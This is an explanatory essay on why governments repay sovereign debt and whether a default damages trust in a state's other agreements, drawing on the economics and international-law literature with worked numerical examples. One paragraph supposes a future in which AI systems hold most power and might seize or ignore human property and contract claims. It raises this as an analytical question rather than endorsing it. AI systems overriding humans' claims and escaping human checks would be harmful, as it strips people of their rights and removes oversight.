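# Does Defaulting on Debt Damage a State's Other Agreements, and Would AI Systems Honour Human Claims for the Same Reason?

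## Why a state's default might matter beyond lending

Sovereign debt is what a government owes on the bonds it sells and on its loans from banks, other governments and bodies such as the World Bank. A sovereign default is a government's failure to pay that debt on the agreed terms. In *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, Borensztein and Panizza (2008) count as a default any case in which a government does not honour the original contract. That includes a restructuring, in which creditors voluntarily accept new terms that lose them money.

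Ethiopia is currently trying to settle a default. It raised $1 billion from its only international bond in 2014 and defaulted in December 2023, when it missed an interest payment of roughly $33 million. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Targets Dec. 18 Settlement to End Nearly Three-Year Eurobond Default* (2026), the finance ministry has offered bondholders $880 million of new bonds for the old ones, a 12% cut in principal, plus cash for three missed interest payments. The exchange will bind all bondholders if holders of at least 75% of the debt consent and the other conditions are met.

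Sovereign defaults are common and come in waves, usually after a lending boom. Borensztein and Panizza count 126 defaults in Latin America and 63 in Africa between 1824 and 2004. More than 70 followed Mexico's suspension of payments in August 1982.

A default hurts the people who lent the money, but it might also matter to others who rely on the government's promises, such as a foreign firm with a factory in the country, a trading partner or a military ally. They have lost nothing on the bonds, but they might wonder what the government's promises to them are now worth. The debate over whether they do grew out of an older puzzle in economics about why governments repay foreigners at all.

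### Why creditors cannot simply collect

When a firm stops paying its debts, its creditors can go to court to force it to hand over assets, restructure or close. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, give two reasons why this works badly against a state. Most of what a state owns lies inside its own borders, and it cannot credibly promise to surrender that property after a default. The law also protects much of its property abroad from seizure.

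Until the middle of the twentieth century, the prevailing doctrine was absolute sovereign immunity, under which a creditor could not sue a state in another country's courts without the state's consent. The United States removed immunity for commercial activity by statute in 1976, and Britain did the same in 1978. American courts treat the sale of bonds as commercial, so creditors can sue, and they often win.

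Creditors can sue a state that defaults, but collecting the money is harder. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, creditors filed almost 140 lawsuits in New York, Italy and Germany by late 2004, and one of them won a judgment for $725 million. Creditors tried to seize diplomatic buildings, the American accounts of the postal service and $105 million of central bank reserves in New York. Panizza and colleagues report that the courts refused every request. Central bank reserves are usually immune from seizure, and some governments have moved assets to the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which has its own legal protections.

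Creditors can sometimes use the courts to make a state pay. The investment fund Elliott Associates bought Peruvian debt at a large discount, refused the settlement that other creditors had taken, and persuaded a Brussels court to halt Peru's interest payments to them. Peru paid Elliott about $56 million to avoid being forced into a second default. Such lawsuits have since become more common. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018), in *Sovereign defaults in court*, assembled four decades of data and found that disputes in American and British courts disrupt a government's access to capital markets, because a court can in effect impose a financial embargo. More recently, Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds* reported that an American appeals court had ruled that Venezuela's domestic law does not block enforcement of nearly $3 billion in defaulted bonds.

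Courts therefore have some power over a defaulting state, but a state with little property abroad can still refuse to pay and keep almost everything it owns. Creditors also cannot count on their own governments to collect by force. Military intervention over debt was rare even before 1929, and the United States had rejected it by the 1930s.

### Repaying in order to borrow again

The classic explanation for why governments repay is that they will want to borrow again. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, illustrate this with a country whose harvest sometimes fails. The country borrows to feed itself in bad years and repays in good ones. If it kept the money instead, lenders would permanently refuse it credit, and it would have no help in the next famine.

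A simplified version of their model has good and bad years that alternate. Write *H* and *L* for income in good and bad years, *B* for the loan that the country takes in each bad year, and *R* for what it repays in the next good one. Let *u* measure the benefit of consuming a given amount, and let *β*, a little below 1, be the weight that the government puts on next year relative to this year. It will repay as long as

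*u(H) − u(H − R) ≤ β[u(L + B) − u(L)]*

The left side is what the country gains now by keeping the money, and the right side is what it loses next year, when income is low and nobody will lend. Since the same two years repeat forever, comparing the two sides once is enough to show whether the country is better off defaulting.

Suppose, for illustration, that *u* is the logarithm, *β* is 0.95 and the interest rate is 5%. If a country's income alternates between 110 and 90, the largest loan it would repay is a little under 10. If its income alternates between 120 and 80, the largest is a little over 29. The country with the larger swings can safely borrow about three times as much because losing credit would hurt it more. Lenders who understand this will set a ceiling on each country's debt and refuse to lend above it at any interest rate. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that charging a higher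 rate cannot replace the ceiling, since a borrower who does not intend to repay does not care what the rate is.

The argument holds only if the country will want to borrow again. A government that plans to borrow only once has no reason to repay, and a lender who knows this will not lend to it. Rapid growth can also weaken the incentive to repay, because a country that expects to be rich may not expect to need credit.

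The story does not fit the facts very well. The threat of permanent exclusion is hard to believe, since after a default both the country and its lenders could usually gain from a new loan. In practice, exclusion is short. Sandleris (2016), in *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, reports that defaulters between 1980 and 2000 regained access to international credit after four and a half years on average, and that the wait shortened in the 1990s. If governments used foreign loans as insurance, private lending to them should rise in bad years, but Panizza and colleagues find that it rises in good ones.

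### Bulow and Rogoff's savings argument

Those problems are empirical, and a defender might hope to fix them. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff raised a more basic one in *Sovereign Debt* (1989). They argue that even if lenders would shut a defaulter out for ever, the threat would fail, because a country that can save abroad does not need its lenders.

Suppose a country's only reason to repay its debt is that it wants to borrow again. Its debt will peak at, say, 100, and the interest rate is 5% on both loans and savings. When the debt reaches that peak, the country considers two plans.

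Under the honest plan, the country keeps dealing with its lenders. Next year it pays them 45, of which 5 is interest, and the debt falls to 60. The year after, the harvest fails. The country pays 3 in interest and borrows 30, which raises the debt to 90 and leaves it with 27 in cash.

Under the other plan, the country defaults and opens an account abroad. In the first year it deposits 40 of the 45 it would have paid its lenders and spends the other 5. By the second year the account has grown to 42. The country withdraws 32, which leaves 10. Its lenders would have supplied only 27, so it is again better off by 5.

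The same method works in every later year. The country keeps in its account the difference between 100 and what it would otherwise have owed. The balance can never fall below zero, because by assumption the debt would never have gone above 100. Each year the country also keeps the 5 in interest that it would have paid on a debt of 100. It gets the same protection against bad harvests as before for less money, so it defaults.

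Lenders can work this out too, so they will never let the debt reach 100. But then some smaller sum is the most the debt will ever reach, and the same reasoning applies to that sum and to every smaller one, so lenders will not lend at all.

An ordinary savings account is enough when everyone can foresee the good and bad years, but when nobody can, a loan may be worth more than savings because lenders may demand less from an unlucky borrower. Bulow and Rogoff deal with this by assuming the country can buy insurance from foreigners. The country puts up as collateral the money it would have repaid, and the insurer promises payments in bad years equal to what the lenders would have advanced. They conclude that a "reputation for repayment" cannot support lending to small countries, and that only direct sanctions can.

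The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a defaulter can keep its savings safely in a foreign account. Eaton and Gersovitz had already noted that a defaulter's assets abroad may be open to confiscation, and in late 1979 banks did seize Iranian balances to set against Iran's debts. In some later models, foreign banks cannot be trusted to pay a defaulter back. In others, banks act together to punish any bank that deals with a defaulter, or politicians who expect to lose office never save enough to replace borrowing. These models show that the wish to borrow again can give a state reason to repay some debt if it has nowhere safe to put its money, or lacks the discipline to leave it there. They do not establish the broader claim that a state must repay or go without help in bad years, because the legal protection of central bank reserves suggests that a safe place often exists.

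### Sanctions, or losses elsewhere

If the loss of future loans is not enough to make governments repay, there must be another reason. One possibility, favoured by Bulow and Rogoff, is that creditors can punish the country directly by obstructing its trade, seizing its goods abroad or denying it the short-term credit that importers need. In their companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989), debtor and creditors can renegotiate at any time, and the country pays whatever share of its output the creditors can extract by threatening its trade. Sanctions can hurt creditors too, so the threat is credible only if they gain something by carrying it out, such as a share of the trade payments they intercept. Panizza and colleagues, reviewing the evidence up to 2009, found limited support for sanctions as the reason governments pay.

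The other possibility is that default harms the country's dealings with people who never lent to it. Bulow and Rogoff raised this themselves, and Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe later modelled it. The savings argument does not obviously apply here. A deposit abroad can replace a loan, since both deliver money in a bad year, but it cannot replace a foreign firm's willingness to build a mine or a neighbour's willingness to sign a treaty. If a default makes these people trust the government less, the government cannot buy back their trust with the money it saved. This is called reputational spillover, a loss of trust in one kind of dealing caused by a breach in another.

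A default can also do wider damage without any loss of trust. Domestic banks often hold a large amount of their own government's bonds, and a default can ruin those banks even if nobody trusts the government less. A fall in investment or trade after a default is therefore not by itself evidence of lost trust.

### What a reputation is

In this debate, an actor's reputation is what others believe, based on its past conduct, about how reliably it will keep its commitments. Honour, by contrast, is a motive of the actor's own. A government moved by honour would pay a debt even if nobody else could ever find out about it, while one that cared only about its reputation would not.

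Reputation also differs from popularity. Sandleris notes that governments trying to avoid default have cut pensions and public wages to find the money. A government that does this may be hated at home while its bondholders trust it. An ally may also like a government and still decline to lend to it.

Reputation is a belief drawn from evidence, so the damage from a default depends on what people infer from it. A government that stops paying during a famine may have had no tolerable alternative, and a careful observer will not conclude that it would break its word in an ordinary year. But bad times do not explain every default. Panizza and colleagues cite a study of defaults since 1820 in which only 62% began when output was below its trend.

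A default can also change beliefs about something other than a state's reliability. Before Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won Brazil's presidency in 2002, investors worried about his party's attitude to property rights and its ability to govern. The stock market lost a third of its value between January and the October election. Once in office, Lula made painful budget cuts to keep paying the debt, and Sandleris reads this as a signal meant for investors and entrepreneurs as well as creditors. People outside the loan were watching, and they may have learned that the new government kept its promises, or just that it was competent and had money in the treasury. Only the first is reputation in the sense that matters here, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

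The same issue arises for an AI order, a possible future society in which many AI systems hold most power and depend on agreements with one another. Humans might still have property, contracts and promised shares of income, but the AI systems might be able to take or ignore these human claims without any court to stop them. Would they honour the claims because a breach would damage their trust in one another, or could they default on humans alone and go on trusting each other as before?

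## How one general reputation could support repayment

In the 1990s the economists Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe wrote a series of papers on how a government that defaults might lose the trust of people who never lent to it. In *Models of Sovereign Debt* (1998), they distinguish two kinds of reputation. A government has a partial reputation if its conduct in one kind of dealing affects how far people trust it in that kind only. It has a general reputation if people who see it as untrustworthy in one relationship also see it as untrustworthy in its others.

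Suppose a government owes money to foreign bondholders and has also promised a foreign mining company not to raise the tax on its mine for twenty years. Then it defaults on the bonds. If the government's reputation is partial, the bondholders trust it less and the company trusts it as much as before. If its reputation is general, the company and the bondholders share one opinion of the government, and the default lowers that opinion. In intermediate cases, the company loses some trust, but less than the bondholders do.

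Cole and Kehoe objected that the older models of repayment were all partial, because a defaulting government in them could lose only its standing with lenders. Bulow and Rogoff had argued that a government able to save abroad can manage without that standing. The conclusion that reputation cannot support debt therefore depends on the assumption that default damages a government's reputation only with lenders.

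### Cole and Kehoe's argument

The argument assumes that outsiders do not know what type of government they are dealing with. In the model, as Panizza and colleagues describe it, lenders cannot tell "honest" governments, which always repay, from "normal" ones, which sometimes do not. Honest governments need no incentive to repay. The puzzle is why a normal government, which will default whenever it gains by doing so, would ever behave like an honest one.

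The argument depends on this ignorance. If everyone already knew that a government was normal, they would learn nothing from a default and have no reason to treat the government differently afterwards. Bulow and Rogoff had concluded that governments can borrow only under threat of legal sanctions, but they assumed complete information. Cole and Kehoe (1991), in *Reputation With Multiple Relationships*, attribute their different conclusion to this assumption. They argue that reputation alone can support large debts if information is incomplete and the government has several relationships that depend on trust.

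Hidden types alone cannot sustain lending. Suppose a normal government deals only with lenders. From time to time it will be tempted to default and put the money in a foreign account. If the relationship goes on long enough, the lenders will work out the government's type. As the length of the relationship grows without limit, the amount they will lend falls to zero, as in Bulow and Rogoff's result.

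The government may also have a second relationship, and Panizza and colleagues use the one with its workers as their example. The workers do not know the government's type either, and they watch how it treats lenders as well as how it treats them. When it defaults, they learn that it is the normal type and may start to doubt the pensions it has promised them. Savings abroad cannot win back that trust, so the workers' reaction deters the government from defaulting, even though they were never owed the debt. Bank depositors or foreign shareholders could react in the same way.

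Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, distinguish between transient and enduring benefits. A country that can save regardless of its past conduct gets only transient benefits from staying on good terms with its bankers, because its own savings can replace those benefits. Some other relationships provide enduring benefits, which arrive every year and which the country cannot get elsewhere. If a default would also damage such a relationship, the fear of losing it can support a large amount of borrowing.

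Banking can give a government either enduring or transient benefits. In *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* (1994), Cole and Kehoe compare two extreme assumptions about bankers. If bankers can default on what they owe to governments, a government gets enduring benefits from a good relationship with them, and its reputation can support a large debt. If bankers must honour their contracts, the benefits are transient and the government can borrow nothing. The outcome depends on whether a defaulter can get the same service from someone who must provide it regardless of the past.

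This argument has an advantage over the older explanation based on exclusion from credit, which required lenders to forgo profitable loans. A mining company that stays away because it expects to be cheated does not give up a deal it wants, so it does not have to be angry about the default or coordinate with anyone.

The weakness is that Cole and Kehoe assume reputation is general. In their 1998 model, people who distrust a government in one relationship distrust it in others, and the large debts follow from that assumption. Bulow and Rogoff had conjectured that spillover might support debt, and Cole and Kehoe's 1996 paper, *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, shows only what would have to hold for the conjecture to be true. It gives no reason to think that a mining company cares how a government treats its bondholders.

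### What a default teaches an outsider

The standard way to calculate how much the mining company's opinion should change is Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the state is reliable. Reliable states default with probability 0.1, because disasters happen to them too, and unreliable states default with probability 0.9. The company could then see a default in two ways. The state might be reliable and unlucky, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or it might be unreliable, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Once a default has happened, the chance that the state is reliable is

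*0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31*

One default has changed the estimate of the state from probably reliable to probably unreliable. If the state had paid, the same calculation would have raised the chance that it is reliable from 0.8 to about 0.97.

The size of the fall depends on how much more often unreliable states default than reliable ones. In a terrible year, reliable states might default with probability 0.6 and unreliable ones with probability 0.95. A default would then lower the estimated chance that the state is reliable only from 0.8 to about 0.72, because many reliable states would default too. In Cole and Kehoe's model, by contrast, the honest government never defaults, so a single default proves that the government is normal, however much people trusted it before.

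The company cares about the state's character only because it affects whether the state will keep its tax promise. Suppose reliable states keep promises of that kind with probability 0.9 and unreliable states with probability 0.1. The company's confidence in the promise was 0.74 before the default and is about 0.35 afterwards, a fall of more than half, even though the company owned none of the state's bonds.

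That step assumes that one trait governs how the state treats both bondholders and mining companies. Suppose the company instead thinks there is an even chance that the two kinds of reliability are the same trait or unrelated. Its estimate of the probability that the state is reliable towards mines then falls only half as far, to about 0.55, and its confidence in the tax promise falls to 0.54. If the company is certain that the traits are unrelated, its confidence in the promise stays at 0.74, and the state has a purely partial reputation.

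### When the loss is large enough to deter default

A loss of trust deters default only if the government would lose more from it than it would gain by defaulting. Let *D* be what the government gains by defaulting now. Let *vᵢ* be the value per period of some other dealing *i*, and let *sᵢ* be the share of that value the government would lose after a default. The discount factor *d* is the weight the government puts on the next period, like *β* in the simplified Eaton and Gersovitz model.

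If the losses start next period and never end, the government weights them by *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). So the prospect of losing trust deters default if

*D ≤ [d / (1 − d)] × (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …)*

Continuing the illustration, suppose the gain from default is 100, *d* is 0.9, and all the government's other dealings are worth 30 a period. The multiplier is then 9, so the other dealings are worth 270 in total. Default is a bad bargain if the government would lose at least 100/270, or about 37%, of that value.

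The government's loss from defaulting depends on how general its partners think its reputation is. Suppose they all reason like the mining company, and the value of each dealing falls in proportion to the partner's confidence. With a fully general reputation, default would cut confidence from 0.74 to 0.35 and the value of the dealings by 53%, so the government repays. If the partners think there is only an even chance that one trait governs everything, the loss is 27% and the government defaults. They would have to be about 70% sure for it to repay. On these numbers, a reputation can protect bondholders without being perfectly general, but a loose connection between debt and everything else will not protect them at all.

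The same condition limits how much debt can be supported. If the gain from default equals the debt, a 53% loss supports a debt of up to about 144. A loss of zero supports no debt, which is what Bulow and Rogoff concluded.

Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt: A Review*, describe the general form of this reasoning, which economists call a participation constraint. Continuing with the agreement must be worth at least as much to the government as walking away, at every date and whatever has happened to the economy, not just on average. A country is never tempted to walk away when it is due to receive money, so the constraint matters when it has to pay. A reputation that is strong enough in most years may fail in a year when a very large payment falls due.

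The wider losses may matter more than the loss of credit. In *Enough Potential Repudiation*, Gelpern and Panizza (2022) report results from a standard quantitative model in which a default directly reduces the country's output. With that cost alone, the country can sustain a debt of 53% of a quarter's output. Adding the damage to its standing in the credit market raises the figure to only 59%, and without the direct cost that damage has no effect on willingness to pay. Willingness to pay in the model therefore depends almost entirely on an output loss that the modellers assumed. Lost trust among investors and trading partners could account for part of that loss, though Gelpern and Panizza also say that research has yet to establish that defaults cause output to fall.

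A default could also do damage by signalling a weak economy, rather than by destroying trust. In Sandleris's model, the government privately knows how strong the economy is, and foreign investors treat its decision to repay or default as a clue. A default makes them expect investment in the country to be less productive, so they invest less. Fear of this can make a government repay even without sanctions or exclusion from credit. Sandleris thinks this direct role of information matters more than reputation and faults Cole and Kehoe for missing it. The mathematics is nearly the same, with "the economy is strong" in place of "the state is reliable", but the two accounts differ on who should react. Bad news about productivity should worry anyone planning to build a factory, but it gives a military ally much less reason to doubt a treaty.

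### Treaties as pledges of reputation

Scholars of international relations and law have made a parallel claim about treaties, which no court can reliably enforce either. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, writes that the most popular theory of why self-interested states obey international law is that they want to protect their reputations, and cites Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) among its sources. Other states believe the promises of a state with a good reputation, and will concede more in return for them.

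Guzman's version of the theory depends on the compliance cost, which is what a state gives up by keeping a given commitment at a given time. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as this cost is below some level *X*, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level *Y*. They change their view of a state only when it surprises them.

Suppose *X* is 50 and *Y* is 20. If keeping a treaty costs 10, both kinds of state will keep it, so nobody learns anything. Guzman's example is a promise between Iceland and Lesotho not to invade each other, which would earn neither any credit. If keeping the treaty costs 80, neither kind of state will keep it, and again nobody learns anything. A state in the middle of a civil war may break an environmental treaty because its officials cannot safely reach parts of the country, and its reputation should survive. Conduct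 shows which kind a state is only when the cost is between 20 and 50.

This is an extreme case of Bayes's rule, in which each kind of state is certain either to comply or not to comply. It fits the earlier point about defaults during a famine, and it means that how much a breach damages a state's reputation depends on how hard the promise was to keep. Observers therefore need some idea of that difficulty, which governments have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

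Guzman later expanded the theory into a book, *How International Law Works* (2008). Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, writes that in Guzman's account states use law to put up their reputations as collateral. A homebuyer who pledges the house will lose it to the bank if the payments stop. A state that signs a treaty similarly stands to lose its reputation if it breaks its word, although nobody can seize that reputation, since it consists of what others think. Guzman compares the damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker further out. In the repayment condition, *sᵢ* is therefore large for dealings that resemble the broken promise and small for others, so Guzman's view falls between a partial and a general reputation.

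In his 2006 essay, Guzman had left open whether a breach in one area damages a state's reputation in others, because he thought reputation would affect behaviour either way. Some critics of reputation rely on an argument by George Downs and Michael Jones that a state has several reputations. Guzman replies that a state which gains a great deal from trade agreements would then guard its reputation in trade more carefully, because nothing it did elsewhere could make up for a breach there. This is a good defence of trade law, but it should not reassure bondholders. If their only protection is the government's concern for its reputation as a borrower, they are relying on the motive that Bulow and Rogoff found too weak to support repayment.

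Brewster raises several difficulties for the theory. One is that a temporary government decides whether to default, while the state bears the loss of reputation. In the earlier illustration, the gain from default is 100 and the state's other dealings are worth 30 a period. A government that cares only about the next two periods would value the loss of all those dealings at about 51, so it would default even though the state would be far worse off.

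Observers may also blame the government rather than the state. Brewster considers how the detention of suspected terrorists at Guantanamo Bay damaged the reputation of the United States. If other countries attribute the detentions to the views of the Bush administration, a new president could repair most of the damage quickly. If they attribute them to what American voters will accept, repair would take several elections. If they blame the power that the constitution gives any president in wartime, no single president could do much about it. So the more a reputation belongs to the state, the less any one government can change it, and the less reason that government has to protect it.

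Spillover from a breach can even make a government more trusted on other agreements. Brewster imagines a Green party coming to power. Its government might be more likely than the last one to honour environmental treaties and less likely to honour a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules. Someone who saw it break the trade agreement could reasonably trust it more on climate. A breach can reveal what a government wants as well as how much it respects its commitments, and in such a case some of the *sᵢ* would be negative.

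Brewster's most serious complaint is that the theory is too loose to test. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002, in breach of world trade rules, one could have used Guzman's account to predict either lasting damage to every kind of American agreement or slight damage confined to politically sensitive goods. The complaint is fair, and Cole and Kehoe face a similar problem. We can use the repayment condition to work out how large the spillover must be, but not how large it is, so a theorist who is free to choose *s* after the event can explain any default or repayment.

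### What later models of hidden types add

*Reputation and Sovereign Default* (2021), by Manuel Amador and Christopher Phelan, also assumes that governments have hidden types, but lets a government's type change over time without outsiders noticing. The government switches between a commitment type, which cannot default, and an opportunistic type, which can. Its reputation is the probability that lenders put on the commitment type. Because the type may have changed since the last default, a ruined reputation can recover.

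A government's reputation can take decades to recover after a default. In an example from Amador and Phelan's companion paper, *Reputation and Partial Default* (2021), an opportunistic government has a 1% chance each year of being replaced by a commitment type, and a commitment type has a 2% chance of being replaced by an opportunist. A full default reduces the government's reputation to zero, and it then takes about 31 years without any default before lenders are certain that the government is the commitment type.

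The repayment condition assumed that the losses never end, so deterrence also depends on how quickly trust recovers. With the same numbers as before, permanently losing 37% of the value of its other dealings was enough to deter the government from defaulting. If partners fully trusted it again after five periods, it would have to lose about 90% of that value in the meantime.

The companion paper also allows defaults of different sizes. Misfortune sometimes forces even the commitment type to write off part of its debt, so a partial default is evidence of opportunism but not proof. Like the mining company, lenders update their beliefs by comparing how often each type would impose a loss of that size. Amador and Phelan find that larger losses for bondholders do more damage to a government's reputation and raise the interest rate on its later bonds by more, which matches the historical record.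 This is because an opportunist gains more by wiping out more debt, so it would never choose a small default if a large one did no more damage to its reputation.

Their reasoning has a further consequence, which I think is the most important lesson of these models for the general argument.

If opportunists never wrote off a quarter of their debt, lenders would assume that any government that did so was a commitment type that had been unlucky. An opportunist could then keep the money it owed and improve its reputation. So opportunists must sometimes default, or default would not count against a government's reputation.

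The same is true of the mining company's calculation. If fear for their reputations made unreliable states default no more often than reliable ones, partners would learn nothing about a state's reliability from a default and would not react to it, so the fear would have no basis. Cole and Kehoe's model avoids this problem because its honest governments never default, so any default reveals a normal government. Where reliable states sometimes fail to pay, a general reputation can make opportunistic default rarer but cannot eliminate it.

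Reputation also depends on outsiders still having something to learn about a government. In Fourakis's (2022) model, governments limit their borrowing partly to signal their type. Transparency initiatives and fiscal rules can weaken that motive, leading governments to borrow too much. The harm is equivalent to a permanent cut in consumption of 0.23% to 0.85%.

Other models show that being reliable may earn a state very little. In *Living in Infamy* (2026), Zachary Stangebye and Mark Wright describe patient and impatient governments that lenders cannot tell apart. A patient government can be forced to borrow as if it were impatient, which Stangebye and Wright offer as a reason many poorer countries have so little access to private lenders. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) reaches a harsher result for contracts in general. If partners can judge reliability only from the contract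 on offer, a less reliable party can copy whatever a more reliable one proposes. Every party then earns only what the least reliable type would earn if partners knew how unreliable it was. A state that wants credit for being reliable therefore needs partners who can see its record.

Most of these models have a single audience, the lenders, and so do not test whether reputations are general. Argentina offers one exception, because its government misreported inflation between 2007 and 2012. *Information Frictions, Reputation, and Sovereign Spreads* (Morelli and Moretti, 2023) estimates that the false figures significantly raised the country's spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky government's bonds. In this case misreporting inflation reduced lenders' trust, whereas Cole and Kehoe's argument requires default to reduce trust in a government's other dealings. The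 case is also weaker evidence of a general reputation because Argentina had linked some of its bonds to inflation, so understating inflation reduced what it paid on them. Investors in its other bonds may have been reacting to how it treated fellow bondholders.

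## Why states may hold separate reputations for separate agreements

A general reputation can support a large debt only if people outside the loan have a reason to trust a government less when it defaults. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that most have no such reason. In their view, all but the newest states have several reputations, and breaching one agreement should reduce trust only in agreements that resemble it in two ways. They write mainly about treaties, but the argument applies to any promise that no court can reliably enforce.

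### Why a state keeps some promises and breaks others

Downs and Jones observe that states keep most of their agreements, but less often than one would expect if every breach endangered all the others. The same state can also be reliable in one agreement and unreliable in another. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States had paid its NATO bills but was behind on its United Nations dues. Officials at each organisation knew how the United States treated the other, but they based their plans on how it treated their own.

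Downs and Jones dispute one possible argument for a single reputation, that a breach reveals the state's underlying character, such as the ideology of its leaders. They reply that a state with a fixed character should be about equally reliable everywhere, just as we expect an honest person to be honest in all her dealings. A state might instead choose how reliable to be as part of a grand strategy, but it could well decide to be more reliable about trade than about the environment. Its partners would notice, and because it would be irrational for them to keep judging it by its average, the state would have several reputations even if it didn't want them.

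The reply about character is weak because a state with one underlying level of honesty could still break some agreements more often if they were harder to keep. Guzman makes this point against the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who also treat uneven compliance as a problem for explanations based on reputation. He argues that if other things also influence a state's decision, there is no reason to expect it to comply with every treaty at the same rate. Uneven compliance therefore shows only that character is not the sole influence on whether a state complies.

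Downs and Jones attribute the unevenness to compliance costs, which change over time in different ways for each agreement. The rest of their argument depends on this explanation. They draw on the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes for three sources of trouble: treaties can be vague, states can lack the capacity to carry them out, and social or economic conditions can change unexpectedly. The United States, with its large area and heavy border traffic, finds the convention on trade in endangered species much harder to enforce than Switzerland does. A mild recession might affect a state's loan repayments, respect for human rights and control of pesticides differently. Even two environmental treaties can differ in how vague they are and how much they cost to carry out.

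In principle, the parties could overcome these fluctuations with a harsh enough penalty, such as ending the treaty for ever after a single breach, which game theorists call the grim strategy. Real treaties have much milder penalties, and Downs and Jones think this is deliberate. Many members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty, did not want strict enforcement because they expected to break the rules themselves at times. When unemployment rises, politicians come under strong pressure to impose tariffs, and it may suit them to give in and accept the penalty until the economy recovers. The parties therefore want a penalty that deters casual cheating but lets a member break its obligations when compliance becomes very burdensome. If so, they expected occasional breaches when they signed and should not be shocked by one.

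### The two conditions

Downs and Jones illustrate the argument with a teenager hired to build a website. He claims to be an expert programmer but cannot solve basic problems. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, his employer might decide that he is untrustworthy and drop a plan to pay him to look after the house, car and pets for two months. If he has always done his work faithfully and his employer has known him since childhood, the employer would naturally conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks. They would then hesitate to let him teach programming to a young daughter, but would still leave him in charge of the pets.

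This example makes the theory look stronger than a default would, because the teenager failed for lack of skill. If he had taken the money and never started work, even an employer who knew him well might start to doubt that he would take care of the pets.

In the general version of the argument, observers should lower their trust in another agreement only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The same or similar sources of fluctuating cost affect it.
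2. The state that broke its promise values it the same as the broken agreement, or less.

The first condition concerns why the state broke the agreement. If a drought made a state break an agreement on sharing a river, its partners in other water agreements have reason to worry, but its partners in a fishing treaty may not.

The second condition is about how much pressure it takes to make a state break an agreement. A state keeps an agreement as long as the benefits outweigh the burdens, so a small added burden is enough to make it abandon an agreement it hardly values, while a valuable agreement can survive a much larger added burden.

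Suppose a state has two agreements, a minor one worth 20 a year to it and a major one worth 60. Keeping either one costs 5 in an ordinary year, 30 in a hard year and 80 in a crisis. The state will break only the minor agreement in a hard year and both in a crisis, so it never breaks the major one alone.

Suppose that 70% of years are ordinary, 25% are hard and 5% are crises, and that outsiders cannot tell which kind of year it is. If the state breaks the major agreement, its partner in the minor one should raise its estimate of a breach from 30% to 100%. If the state breaks the minor agreement, its partner in the major one should raise its estimate of a breach from 5% to about 17%.

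On these numbers, the second condition is a little too strict. The major partner learns from the breach of the minor agreement that a crisis is more likely than it had thought. But its agreement will probably still survive, and if the partner can see that the year is hard but not a crisis, it has no reason to worry.

Downs and Jones apply this to American military commitments. When a small number of Haitian security forces stopped American troops from landing at Port-au-Prince on a United Nations mission, an American policy maker reportedly called the embarrassment a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone then rushed to assure Germany that the United States would still defend it, since no German official would have thought the United States valued the two commitments equally. A small state that thought it mattered to Washington about as much as Haiti did would have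 had more reason to worry. This is plausible, but Downs and Jones infer what German officials thought from their theory and cite no evidence of it.

The second condition implies that if a state betrays an important partner, all the less important ones with similar agreements should take notice, while important partners can ignore the betrayal of an unimportant one. Reputation therefore gives the most protection to powerful states, which need it least. Downs and Jones limit this to agreements whose benefits a state can withhold from a particular partner, such as trade agreements and alliances. Breaching a treaty on a shared good like clean air hurts every member, so the reputational effect depends on how much the state values the treaty as a whole.

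They illustrate the first condition with a trade dispute over bananas between the United States and its European allies, which took place while they were working together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia. Americans complained about European protectionism and a lack of commitment to multilateralism, but the complaints had little effect on the war. The pressures that made governments protect banana growers had little to do with those that might have made them abandon a military campaign.

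### New states and new regimes

A new state is an exception. It has no record of keeping some kinds of promise and breaking others, so observers have little choice but to draw broad conclusions from whatever it does first. Downs and Jones make the same exception for a new regime that people see as a sharp break with the country's past, because its predecessor's record is then a poor guide.

New governments have a strong incentive to keep their early promises. Other states are likely to test them with minor agreements before risking anything large. If a new government expects its later agreements to be worth more than its first ones, it can gain by keeping early promises it would otherwise break.

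Downs and Jones do not expect this to last. Each new agreement gives observers more information, and soon they can tell where the state is reliable and where it is not. This happens quickly in trade, where a state has many chances to comply or cheat. It takes longer in alliances, because an ally may go decades without having to fight. They suggest that this slowness may be why security specialists talk so much about reputation and disagree so much about how a particular act will affect it.

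The exception helps explain why investors paid attention to Lula when he took office in Brazil. He had no record as president, so they could learn about much more than debt from his decision to keep paying it. They would have learned less from the same decision by a government that had been in power for twenty years.

### What a default should teach other partners

Downs and Jones mention loans only in passing, but one can apply their conditions to a sovereign default by asking what made the debt hard to pay. Usually, the government ran short of tax revenue, foreign currency or both.

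Several other promises depend on the same money as debt repayment. One is currency convertibility, a promise to let people exchange local money for foreign currency. A government that has no dollars for its bondholders may soon have none for a foreign firm that wants to send its profits home. Trade credit, the short-term lending that lets importers pay for goods after receiving them, is also at risk, because importers need those dollars to repay it. Foreign firms and banks that rely on either promise have good reason to react to a default, even if they think the government is honest.

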